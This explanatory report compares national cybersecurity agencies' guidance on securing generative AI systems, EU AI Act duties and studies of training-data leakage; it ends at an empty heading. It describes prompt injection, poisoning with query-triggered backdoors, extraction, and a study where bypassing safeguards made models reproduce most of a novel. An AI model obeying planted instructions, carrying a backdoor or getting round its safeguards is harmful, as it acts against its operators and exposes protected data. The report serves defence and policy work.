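# Securing generative AI systems: what national cybersecurity agencies advise, and when sensitive data needs a qualified cloud

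## What are the agencies' guides, and what is a generative AI system made of?

A national cybersecurity agency advises on the security of a country's computer systems and helps defend them. France has ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information), Germany the BSI, the United Kingdom the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia the ACSC, part of its signals intelligence agency. Since late 2023 these agencies have published guides on building, buying and running generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or program code using a model trained on a large body of data. ANSSI also advises on which cloud services should host this software when the data is sensitive, based on whether the service has a formal state qualification.

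ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) contains 35 recommendations, R1 to R35, for businesses and government departments. It covers systems based on large language models (LLMs), which generate human-like text, and focuses on four uses: summarising documents, finding information in them, running chatbots and writing source code.

### The main guides by date

- 26 November 2023: *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, by the NCSC and CISA, with 23 organisations co-sealing the text according to CISA (2023).
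- 15 April 2024: NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency with six partner agencies.
- 29 April 2024: ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*.
- 7 February 2025: ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint risk analysis with co-signers from 18 countries.
- 22 May 2025: NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), on protecting the data that trains and feeds AI systems.
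- 11 August 2025: *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which appears in ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* and is a joint paper with the BSI.
- 1 May 2026: *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) released with five partner agencies.
- 12 May 2026: *Software Bill of Materials for AI*, a minimum list of what an inventory of an AI system's components should contain, by the G7 (2026) countries' agencies.

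The guides come from two groups of agencies, and Britain's NCSC signs with both. Agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued the American-led guides of 2024 and 2025, and Canada joined them for the first. ANSSI works mostly with European partners, and no American agency co-signed its risk analysis of February 2025.

The French guide is also getting old. ANSSI's page for it is dated April 2024, and the guide's changelog lists only version 1.0. CERT-FR (2026), the agency's incident-response arm, still refers readers to it in a threat summary that recommends regular reassessment because usage is changing so fast.

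### Guidance, binding rules and qualifications

All of these documents are guidance, which an organisation may decline to follow. ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024), the French original of the guide, states most clearly that its recommendations have no normative force unless a regulation provides otherwise. The English version, a courtesy translation, omits that sentence but uses the word "must" often, so someone who reads only the translation could easily mistake the recommendations for law. Under R9, for instance, an AI system must be unable to carry out critical actions automatically.

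ANSSI's guide recommends hosting AI systems in trusted environments (R11). Beside this recommendation, ANSSI warns that French public administrations, such as ministries, must apply rule R9 of the government circular "Cloud au centre" (a different rule from the guide's own R9). This obligation does not extend to private companies, for which R11 is only advice.

A qualification is a state agency's decision, after an audit, that a named service meets the agency's requirements and that the agency recommends it for a stated use. Customers don't have to use a qualified service unless a binding rule makes qualification a condition of hosting. In R14, ANSSI recommends a cloud service with its SecNumCloud qualification for certain deployments in a public cloud (computing rented over the internet on infrastructure that customers share). For security audits, it mentions firms that hold a different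 qualification, PASSI.

Advice can also become mandatory through a company's own policy. Clusif's *Modèle de PSSI IA* (2025), a model security policy from a French association of information security professionals, reuses much of ANSSI's text with stricter verbs. For example, ANSSI "strongly" recommends against using generative AI to write blocks of code for cryptography, access rights or sensitive data processing, while Clusif forbids it. Staff at a company that adopts the model policy must follow that ban, whatever the legal status of ANSSI's text.

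The law sometimes requires a measure that a guide treats as voluntary, so an organisation can't decide whether to skip it from the guide alone. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts the voluntary inventory guidance with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The G7 agencies also acknowledge that law in some jurisdictions may already cover certain elements.

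### The parts of a system

ANSSI distinguishes the AI model from the AI system. The model is a neural network and its parameters, mostly the numerical "weights" that training adjusts. The system is the whole application around it. Most of what an organisation can configure lies outside the model.

Suppose a ministry runs an assistant that answers staff questions from its own files. With every part in place, a question could travel like this:

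1. An employee types a question, called a query or prompt, into the interface.
2. An input filter checks the query and can block it if it looks malicious or has no business purpose.
3. The system searches a vector database, an index that represents documents as lists of numbers so that software can compare them, and adds what it finds to the query. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents may come from the ministry or from outside partners.
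4. The model reads the enlarged query and generates an answer.
5. An output filter checks the answer for sensitive information or details of the model's internals, and may cap its length.
6. Plugins, if there are any, connect the system to other software, such as office tools, or in riskier cases to network equipment or identity management.
7. Logs record the query, the processing, the calls to databases and plugins, and the response.

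ANSSI offers its architecture as an example and says that some systems lack some of the functions. In this architecture, the system reformats the employee's query and adds to it before the model receives it. ANSSI asks for the logs to include both the original query and the text the model received, because an investigator who has only the employee's question cannot tell what made the model answer as it did.

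A generative AI system also includes people. Users, developers, administrators and auditors each have access to some part of it, and these groups usually change from one phase of its life to the next.

ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, a short definition of the field, places vulnerabilities at three levels: individual components, the architecture that joins them, and the integration of the AI system into a wider information system. In the ministry's case, a tampered weights file would be a component problem, a database lookup that bypasses the filters would be an architecture problem, and an unnecessary connection to the mail server would be an integration problem. Any software can fail at these levels, but under ANSSI's definition an AI system differs in having at least one component that contains a model produced by statistical learning from data.

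### Training, deployment and production

ANSSI divides the life of a generative AI system into three phases. In training, developers produce the model from selected data. In deployment, they integrate it into an application, test it and move it into service. In production, or inference, people use it. The phases form a cycle because an organisation may later retrain the model, though retraining usually repeats only the final adjustments (fine-tuning or alignment). The phases can also take place in different locations, for example with training in a public cloud and deployment and production on the organisation's own premises.

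Other agencies divide the life cycle differently. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) lists four stages in the 2023 joint guidelines: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partners use six stages from NIST, the US standards institute: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, and operate and monitor. The number of stages matters little. Unlike both, ANSSI has no separate design phase, although several of its recommendations apply from the design stage and R2 calls for a risk analysis before training starts.

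Phases matter because damage done in one carries into later ones. For a system already in production, ANSSI treats training as part of the supply chain. Someone who corrupts the training data also corrupts the model, and therefore the running system, without touching the production machines.

### Who is responsible when parts are bought in

An organisation can buy almost any of this from a supplier, and what it buys changes what it has to secure. ANSSI states in R1 and R2 that security measures depend heavily on how the parties share responsibility, and that the risk analysis has to cover subcontracting in each phase.

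If the organisation rents only the hosting, it still runs its own application, but on another company's machines. It has to choose a host that meets the confidentiality and integrity needs of each phase. If it pays a provider to train the model, the provider also holds the training data. In that case, ANSSI advises the organisation to ensure encryption, separation from the provider's other customers, secure key management, and deletion of the data before anyone else uses the machines.

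An organisation that uses a ready-made model can run it entirely in-house and keep its own data there, but it did not see how the model was trained. An untrustworthy supplier could have trained the model to misbehave whenever it receives a particular query. ANSSI suggests auditing such a model or keeping it out of critical applications.

Other customers buy the whole service, as users of ChatGPT or DeepL do, and control neither the model nor the systems around it. ANSSI writes that confidentiality and separation between clients then "rely solely on trust in the service provider". These customers can only choose what to send and, where the tool connects to office software, which files it may open. ANSSI covers this case in a closing section of two recommendations, R34 and R35.

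Subscribers get even less from some of the other guides. The NCSC aimed the 2023 guidelines primarily at providers of AI systems. The NSA wrote its 2024 guide for organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, and excluded those that only use AI that others deploy. One argument for starting with providers is that users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to deal with the risks themselves, according to the 2023 guidelines as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023). But customers still have to decide whether to sign a contract. In a crisis exercise on AI that ANSSI ran in 2025, clear responsibilities between supplier and client proved critical to managing vulnerabilities, as did knowing which libraries, data and outside components a model depends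 on.

### Classes of attack and what they damage

ANSSI treats a generative AI system as a standard business application that needs the same baseline protection as any other. Such systems also face attacks specific to AI, which ANSSI divides into three classes taken from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The 2025 joint analysis divides these attacks in a similar way but uses different names.

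| ANSSI's term (2024) | Closest term (2025) | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Evasion | Hijacks a system in production through malicious queries | A public chatbot gives answers that embarrass its owner |
| Infection | Poisoning | Alters training data or inserts a backdoor | A particular query sets off a hidden malicious action |
| Exfiltration | Extraction | Steals information from a system in production | An outsider recovers other users' queries |

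These classes are rough, and prompt injection, an important attack, fits them badly. It means planting instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model acts against its operator's wishes. In the indirect form, the attacker sends no query but leaves the instructions in a web page or an email for the system to pick up. ANSSI and its co-signers discuss this separately from the three classes, under the connections between AI systems and other software. They also call a compromise of the hosting infrastructure, which needs no AI-specific technique, a "plausible and critical" route of attack.

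ANSSI names four security properties that an attack can compromise. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to see sensitive data can see it. A model breaches it by repeating sensitive passages from its training data to an outsider. Integrity means that nobody can alter the system's behaviour unnoticed, for example by editing the model's weights or inserting malicious code into a software library. Availability means that the service stays usable, which a flood of malicious requests can prevent. Traceability is the ability to account for what the system did. If nobody logged the plugin calls, investigators may never learn how a malicious email was sent from inside the organisation.

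ANSSI's separate definition of AI cybersecurity lists only confidentiality, integrity and availability. Traceability differs from those three because it mostly helps people investigate and make repairs after an incident.

### What ANSSI's guide leaves out

ANSSI's guide excludes data quality and model performance. It also excludes ethics, privacy, intellectual property, business secrecy and the protection of personal data, which it says are outside the agency's expertise. The guide still lists personal data among the things never to send to a public AI service, and a warning beside its logging recommendation refers readers to the CNIL's requirements.

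ANSSI's guide sets performance aside because the agency reserves the word cybersecurity for cases with an attacker. A model that invents a fact without being provoked is a problem of safety, meaning dependable operation. ANSSI concedes that the two can overlap. In one of its examples, an AI system that writes firewall rules from plain-language requests gets one wrong, and an intruder exploits the error, though no attacker caused it. An organisation that followed the guide but never measured whether its model gives correct answers could therefore still suffer a breach, which is perhaps why R24 recommends testing the quality of answers anyway.

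The most outdated omission in ANSSI's guide is agents, AI systems that plan and act through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub, notes this omission in its *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026). (The French text mentions "agents conversationnels", but those are chatbots.) Some of the advice still applies to agents, since ANSSI restricts automatic actions and asks organisations to control plugins. But agents exist to take the sort of automatic action that ANSSI restricts. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), describes the agent guide of May 2026 as the first joint guidance on the subject. It came out two years after the French guide, and ANSSI was not among the six agencies that produced it.

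## What should be decided before a system is built or bought?

Security by design means choosing a system's protections while the design is still easy to change. For a generative AI system, the choices come roughly in this order: what the system is for, what it consists of, who looks after each part, which attacks matter most, and what to do about them in each phase.

The first decision is whether to use AI at all. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, a joint text published in November 2023, advises that providers should be confident AI is the best way to do the task before turning to AI-specific design choices. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is firmer, stating that an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system "shall" document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plans for reducing them. None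 of ANSSI's 35 recommendations covers whether to use AI.

A simpler model with fewer functions is often safer. The NCSC suggests that a simple, transparent model may be a better choice than a large one that nobody can interpret. Unneeded functions also give attackers more to exploit. The UK government gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one of them.

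The NCSC acknowledges that security by design takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argues that it prevents costly redesigns later. It gives no figures for either claim.

### Mapping the parts and dividing the work

Under R2, ANSSI asks for a map of everything connected to the model: outside software libraries, data sources and linked applications. The map should mark the parts that process the organisation's own data, especially users' queries. In the ministry's assistant described earlier, those parts are the vector database and the logs.

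The analysis also has to cover who a bad answer could affect. A wrong answer might mislead only the employee who asked. But if another application automatically publishes the assistant's text, an attacker who gets a malicious link into an answer can reach people who have never used the assistant.

ANSSI sets its deadline before training, which suits an organisation that trains its own model. For an organisation that buys an already trained model, the equivalent deadline is before it signs the contract, because the supplier has less reason to answer questions afterwards.

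In the American-led guide of April 2024, the NSA tells organisations to require a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how, from the system's main developer. The deployment team should then use it to plan its own defences, and the organisation should write its security requirements into the contract. The UK government says that developers shall tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and that operators shall pass the warning on to users.

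In their joint risk analysis of February 2025, ANSSI and its partners also suggest checking a supplier's reputation and financial health, and whether the contract contains a reversibility clause, which lets the customer take its data back and leave. They ask whether the customer could move the data out in the time available, since transferring a huge archive could take months. They also ask whether to use a cloud at all. For some French data, the law restricts the choice of host.

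Campus Cyber advises organisations to assess every proof of concept properly before it goes into production. A trial that gradually becomes the real service may never have had a risk analysis.

### What attackers have done so far

To analyse risk, an organisation needs some idea of which attacks happen. ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a summary of the threat in 2025, mostly separates what attackers have done to AI systems from what they could do.

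The incidents it describes come from outside reports. Between 2022 and 2023, criminals used password-stealing software to compromise more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they resold on forums. In 2023, Samsung employees disclosed sensitive information about semiconductor technology by using ChatGPT at work, with no attacker involved. Code-writing models also sometimes generate names of software packages that don't exist, and attackers publish malicious packages under those names for developers to install, a practice called "slopsquatting".

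ANSSI had received no reports of tampering with the training data of a generative AI system, but it treats such tampering as a risk. It also says that open-source coding models could install a backdoor on a user's machine as soon as they are downloaded, and that attackers could exploit flaws in Model Context Protocol (MCP) software, which connects models to outside tools and data.

None of the reported incidents required breaking into an organisation's own AI system. An organisation whose staff only use public chatbots should therefore start its analysis with passwords and what staff paste into the chat window. One that writes software with AI should start with the packages it installs.

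The absence of known poisoning cases is limited evidence that the attack is rare, because some cases may have gone unnoticed. The UK government expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Opinions also vary on how difficult the attack is. In the 2025 joint analysis, ANSSI and its partners wrote that it takes significant effort, since developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. A year later, ANSSI cited work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough, whatever the size of the training set. These views can both be true, because an attacker who has written 250 documents still has to get them into the training data. That is much easier when a developer collects text from the open web than when a ministry adjusts a model on its own files.

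### Analysing the risks

For the analysis itself ANSSI suggests its own method, EBIOS Risk Manager, though it accepts others. A team works through five workshops:

1. Set the scope, list what is worth protecting and check the existing security against a baseline.
2. Identify who might attack and what they would want.
3. Sketch the broad routes to that goal, including routes through suppliers and partners.
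4. Work out the technical steps of each route and how likely it is to succeed.
5. Decide which risks to reduce, and how, and which to accept.

For the ministry's assistant, participants in the second workshop might name a foreign intelligence service that wants draft policies. In the third, they might identify a partner organisation whose documents go into the database, and in the fourth, an instruction hidden in one of those documents.

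Campus Cyber recommends adding a questionnaire on AI to the method, and lets organisations use an equivalent method depending on how sensitive and complex the project is. The UK government asks for new threat modelling whenever a new setting or configuration option creates security risks. It also lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk, and warns that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place.

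### Measures against tampering before launch

R1 calls for security measures in every phase, and R5 adds DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into the routine work of writing and releasing software. ANSSI lists automated tests of the code both at rest and while it runs, careful storage of passwords and keys, signed code, and tight limits on who can use the release tools. Campus Cyber adds that data scientists need training in these tools because the rules apply to people who build models as much as to programmers.

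ANSSI also recommends separate environments for training, deployment and production (R12), partly because different people usually work in each. Without separation, an intruder who got into a developer's test machine could then alter the live model. Full separation gives each environment its own network, servers, storage and accounts.

Even large companies struggle with this. The working group behind the Campus Cyber guide included staff from BNP Paribas, EDF, Renault and Airbus's defence business, and all the contributors had trouble getting access to GPUs, the processors that run AI models. They found that GPU costs make it impossible to have separate servers for each phase within a corporate group, and they all had difficulty keeping storage physically separate.

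The guide offers substitutes, such as renting GPU time in a cloud, dividing storage by software instead of hardware, and differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a dataset so that it reveals less about individuals. Differential privacy limits what a stolen dataset reveals, but it does not stop an intruder from moving from one machine to the next. Separate accounts and networks help prevent this movement and need no extra GPUs.

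Attackers can also get in through the release process. In one ANSSI attack scenario, the attacker takes over an outside testing service and sends a misleading result back to the tools that assemble and release new versions, so a bad version could pass as a good one. In R22, ANSSI asks organisations to run deployments from a separate administration network, and in the surrounding text it calls for dedicated, hardened workstations. These measures make it harder to hijack the process through an administrator's everyday laptop. They would not expose a false result from a trusted testing service, so that service also has to appear on the R2 map.

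R23 recommends security testing before launch, of four kinds:

- ordinary penetration tests of the web servers, databases and other standard parts;
- security tests of the code written for the system;
- automated tests for weaknesses specific to AI models, such as attempts to extract the model;
- manual attacks by auditors, for more sophisticated scenarios.

The other agencies agree that systems should be tested. The NCSC advises providers to release a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The NSA recommends that outside experts do audits and penetration tests, because an internal team may overlook its own mistakes. The UK government's code requires testing before deployment but only recommends independent testers.

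Testing will miss a backdoor if the tester never sends the query that triggers it. Testing under R23 is therefore a poor substitute for knowing where a model came from.

ANSSI suggests repeating R24's tests of answer quality at intervals after launch, to catch malfunctions early. Campus Cyber warns organisations to take care over how they measure quality. An organisation can't tell whether a system has failed a test unless it has first decided what counts as a good answer.

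### Measures for a system in use

Some AI systems learn continuously from what users send them, so an attacker could change a system's behaviour by feeding it bad examples. ANSSI strongly recommends against retraining a model directly in production (R21). Instead, the organisation should return the model to the training environment, retrain it on selected and tested data, and go through all three phases again. It can do this on a schedule (monthly, for example), when performance falls below a threshold, or on demand. Campus Cyber adds that a person should approve the retrained model before it returns to service.

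Britain's NCSC is less strict and accepts continuous learning as long as the provider checks and cleans the data. This keeps a model current with less work, but the model's security then depends on the quality of the checks. The French rule is easier to follow and audit for an organisation without a team to run these checks.

For systems reachable from the internet, ANSSI recommends a secure gateway (R13). A reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests and passes them on, sits in front of the AI system. One firewall filters traffic from the internet, and another filters the traffic passed on to the AI system. These security functions should not all share one hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, because an attacker who broke into it could control them all. The AI system must also not use the organisation's internal staff directory to check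 logins, because an attacker who broke into the chatbot might then gain access to the organisation's other systems. A gateway does little against prompt injection, since malicious questions arrive through the same permitted channel as legitimate ones.

Services open to the public need more (R33). ANSSI recommends that organisations:

- train the model only on publicly available data, so that users who manage to extract it learn nothing secret;
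- make users log in;
- analyse every query, and check every response before sending it;
- protect the history of conversations;
- prepare for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, and secure the website itself.

R13 and R33 together mean that a public service needs its own user accounts. Checking each response also takes time and computing power, and the guide has no advice on how much delay is acceptable.

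In R15, ANSSI asks for at least a bypass procedure so that people can work without AI when the system fails. In their 2025 analysis, ANSSI and its partners also warn that after years of heavy use, an organisation may have nobody left who can do the task by hand. A written procedure would not help then. Campus Cyber has the most practical answer, which is to simulate outages periodically, include the AI system in crisis exercises, and keep a way to switch the model off during an incident.

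For failures, the NSA instead recommends automated rollback, which returns the system to its last known good version. Rollback is quick and keeps the service running, but it doesn't help if every version has the same flaw, as could happen if someone poisoned the model before delivery. The agency also wants operators to be able to cut all inbound connections in a major incident. Operators who do this will also need the kind of fallback that the French guidance describes.

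The evidence for these measures is uneven. Separate environments, gateways and a protected release process defend against ordinary intrusions, which threaten any business software, so they make sense even if nobody poisons a model. The case for banning retraining in production depends more on an attack that ANSSI has not yet seen, but the ban also guards against accidental malfunctions and causes little inconvenience in a system that rarely needs updating.

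### Where the guides differ

| Guide | Main readers | Coverage | Example of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, November 2023 | Providers of AI systems | Design to maintenance | Make the most secure setting the default |
| NSA, April 2024 | Organisations that run AI built by others | Deployment and operation | Require two people for access to model weights |
| ANSSI, April 2024 | Businesses and government departments using LLMs | Training, deployment and production | Give each phase its own environment |
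| ANSSI and partners, February 2025 | Users, operators, developers and policy-makers | Overview of risks, with a checklist | Plan a way of working without AI |

All four documents start from ordinary software security, and they agree on analysing risks, examining suppliers and restricting access. They differ mostly because they were written for different readers. The 2023 guidelines set out what a provider should achieve and leave the method open. The American-led guide expands two of their four stages and is the most demanding on technical controls, including vaults for model weights and backups that nobody can alter. These controls are strict because the guide was meant for owners of national security systems and defence contractors, as NSA (2024) explains in its announcement. A small company that copied all of them would probably be overspending.

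The 2025 analysis is the least technical of the four and the best starting point for a manager. Only one of its five main scenarios, a malfunction caused by a corrupted training database, depends on poisoning. The others are an attack on the hosting, an attack through a supplier, movement between connected systems, and human or organisational failure. The last fits the Samsung case and covers "shadow AI", the use of public AI tools without the IT department's approval.

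### From advice to obligation

In France, Campus Cyber has done the most to turn ANSSI's recommendations into tasks. Its guide is most useful where members tried a measure and had problems, as with R12, or where it offers a weaker fallback. It calls ANSSI's advice on the internet gateway and public services exhaustive and largely repeats it.

The UK government's code of January 2025 is voluntary, but it is worded like a technical standard, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most of its 13 principles name the groups responsible, such as developers, the operators who deploy a system, or the custodians who control its data. The code also covers the end of a system's life, when the owners must dispose of data and models securely, a stage missing from ANSSI's three-phase cycle. In a public consultation in 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan for a code and a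 standard, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. These figures do not show whether the requirements prevent attacks.

The code then became the basis of a European standard. ETSI, a European standards body, used the British code and the 2023 guidelines to write a technical specification. It then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries to upgrade the specification to a standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026 (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). The standard keeps the 13 principles and five stages. A customer can now name it in a contract instead of negotiating which agency's guide to follow.

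Following EN 304 223 does not prove compliance with EU law. Under the AI Act, a standard creates a presumption of compliance only if it is harmonised and its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry for the standard, lists no related directive or regulation. ETSI says the standard can support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but a committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develops the standards meant to underpin the Act.

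Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the life cycle, with measures against poisoning, deceptive inputs and breaches of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. "High-risk" is a legal category based largely on how a system is used. It includes a system that ranks job applicants, but probably not an assistant that only helps staff find documents.

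*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its deadlines. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms the new date on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028. The obligations for general-purpose AI models already apply, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. These include a separate cybersecurity duty, in Article 55, for models that pose systemic risk.

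Neither duty comes with a list of measures as concrete as ANSSI's. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in both articles and is meant to inform the harmonised standards. Until those standards exist, a company building a high-risk system has to judge for itself what level of security is "appropriate", and a documented risk analysis is the best way to defend that judgement.

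## How does sensitive data leak, and what do the agencies ask for?

Sensitive data can get out of a generative AI system without anyone breaking in. An employee pastes it into an outside service, a model repeats part of its training data, or a document search returns a file that the person asking has no right to see. Logs, shared processors and encrypted network traffic can expose some of it too. (Attackers can also extract data through prompt injection, where the main defence is to limit what the system may read and do.)

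In R7, ANSSI asks organisations to look for these weak points at the design stage by mapping every dataset used in each phase. This includes training data, test sets and, in production, the vector database and any other documents the system consults. The map must also cover users' questions and the system's answers, and it can include the model's parameters if the organisation wants to keep them secret. Mapping takes more work than listing databases, because one training set can mix public, partner and internal data, and the same documents may be used in both training and production.

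### Staff who send data to public services

Under R34, staff must never put the organisation's sensitive data into a query to a generative AI tool on the internet. To ANSSI, sending a document to such a tool amounts to saving it on the vendor's own storage. The agency names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity, and lists the data that must stay out of them:

- classified information, and information with the French restricted marking *Diffusion Restreinte*;
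- research that France protects as part of the nation's scientific and technical potential;
- personal data;
- the company's contractual, legal and financial data;
- passwords and access keys.

The same rule applies to anyone who uses these tools to produce synthetic training data, presumably because people tend to paste in real records as examples.

A single upload can expose many people. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* reports that the spreadsheet held personal information on 2,031 people in a housing programme, including addresses, dates of birth and some health information. Nobody had hacked the agency, and it found no evidence that outsiders had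 obtained the data, but it needed forensic analysts to work out what the employee had exposed.

TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* (2026), citing a Politico story, reports that CISA's own acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The uploads, which became public in January 2026, set off internal security warnings and a damage assessment. Most staff in the parent department could not open ChatGPT at the time, but CISA's information office had given Gottumukkala a temporary exception, according to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. Grassley (2026), chair of the US Senate's judiciary committee, then wrote to ask whether the reports were accurate and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to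 remove the documents.

Neither organisation had approved ChatGPT for general use, but nothing stopped the employee in New South Wales from using it. After the breach, the NSW Reconstruction Authority blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its core systems. The limit on downloads is probably the more reliable measure, since employees can't upload a spreadsheet they were unable to export. CISA did block ChatGPT, but it made an exception for a senior official with access to sensitive documents.

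### Does a business contract change the answer?

ANSSI gives two reasons for R34. Customers don't control the service, so they must trust the provider. Most providers also collected what users sent and used it to improve their models, at least in 2024. Vendors now sell business versions whose contracts limit how they use customers' data. If a vendor promises not to train on that data and keeps the promise, the customer's text will not resurface in a later model's answers.

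Even with a contract, the customer does not fully control its data. The contract may let the customer claim damages after a leak, but the customer can learn little from it about how well the vendor separates one client from another. The vendor may also keep conversations for some time, and a thief with an employee's password could read them. This is a real concern because stolen ChatGPT accounts are bought and sold. A contract also cannot override a foreign law that compels the vendor to hand data over.

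The ban is, however, stricter than the rules most organisations apply to other software. Many already keep payroll files and contracts with an outside email or storage provider whose machines they don't control. ANSSI accepts sensitive data in a public cloud when the host has a SecNumCloud qualification (R14), so it objects more to trust without verification than to outside providers. The list under R34 is also so broad that a legal or purchasing department could hardly use these tools. Some staff would then probably turn to personal accounts, where the employer has no contract with the vendor.

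A flat ban still makes sense for free public tools, and for classified or *Diffusion Restreinte* information, which has its own state rules, but it is too broad for ordinary business data. An organisation could reasonably allow a business version for named types of data once it has checked how long the vendor keeps conversations, who can read them, whether the vendor trains on them and what independent audits exist. It should also block the free version of the same product, because staff can easily confuse the two. A small organisation with nobody to make these checks may be better off with ANSSI's rule, which is easy to understand.

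### Models that repeat their training data

ANSSI considers a model as sensitive as the data used to train or later retrain it, because models can "regurgitate", or generate text close to their training data. A model fine-tuned on confidential files is therefore confidential too, which affects where it can run, who may copy it and who may ask it questions. ANSSI tells organisations to assume that anyone who can use a trained model could access its training data, so R18 strongly recommends training a model only on data that its users may legitimately see.

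A document database does not have this problem because it stores each memo as a separate record with a list of people who may open it. Software can check that the person asking is on the list before it returns anything, and an administrator can change the list or delete the record.

Trained weights have no such record. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the training text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. One memo changes many weights slightly, and thousands of other texts change the same weights. No identifiable part of the finished file corresponds to the memo, so an administrator has nothing to attach a permission to. Every user's question also runs through the same weights, whatever that user's rank.

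#### How much comes back out

Commercial models can reproduce very long passages from books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of a book each reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. When the researchers used a bypass, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the novel and GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4%.

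But most of the team's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an earlier study had found in the weights of an open model. Copies and quotations of a bestseller also probably appear throughout the training data, so these results are a poor guide to how much of an internal memo a model would reproduce. The study is more informative about safeguards, because all four companies had measures against this kind of output and all four models still produced some of the book.

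*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the office case. The researchers fine-tuned four small models, of one to two billion parameters, on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then tested whether someone who knew the text just before a planted value could get the model to reveal it.

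Models leaked far more of the values that were repeated in training. In a check that used the same 50 values throughout, Gemma-2-2B leaked none when each appeared once, 36% at 5 repetitions and 90% at 10. Leakage also varied widely between models. At 10 repetitions, LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked 64.4% of its planted values and Gemma-3-1B almost none, though Gemma-3-1B reached 61.7% at 50 repetitions. The setup probably increased leakage, because part of the training taught the models to output personal data.

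The researchers also tried differential privacy, this time adding the noise during training. In the main test, no data leaked in 9,600 attempts. But the models performed worse. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, Gemma-2's from 87% to 74%, and VaultGemma's from 54% to 32%, about what guessing among three answers would score. Campus Cyber's fallback for organisations that cannot separate their servers could therefore make a small model useless for some tasks.

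Repetition may matter less in real files. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that included 26,306 discharge summaries from a German university hospital. The models had to draft follow-up plans, so patients' names appeared in the text they read but not in the text they had to write. A name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models reproduced it. The researchers suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made it learn about ten times faster.

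The hospital study also shows that leaks are easy to overcount, because some correct answers are guesses at common names. In its stronger test, the smallest LLaMA model produced the right name 91 times after fine-tuning on the hospital's files, compared with 25 times before. For models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count.

ANSSI's assumption that any user could reach the training data is therefore too pessimistic for a typical record, especially one that appears only once. It is still a sensible rule, because nobody can reliably predict which records will leak, so an organisation has to protect the whole model as if any of them could. Noor and colleagues tested three standard privacy scores as predictors, and the overall results ranged from 0.54 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

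#### Finding out who was in the data

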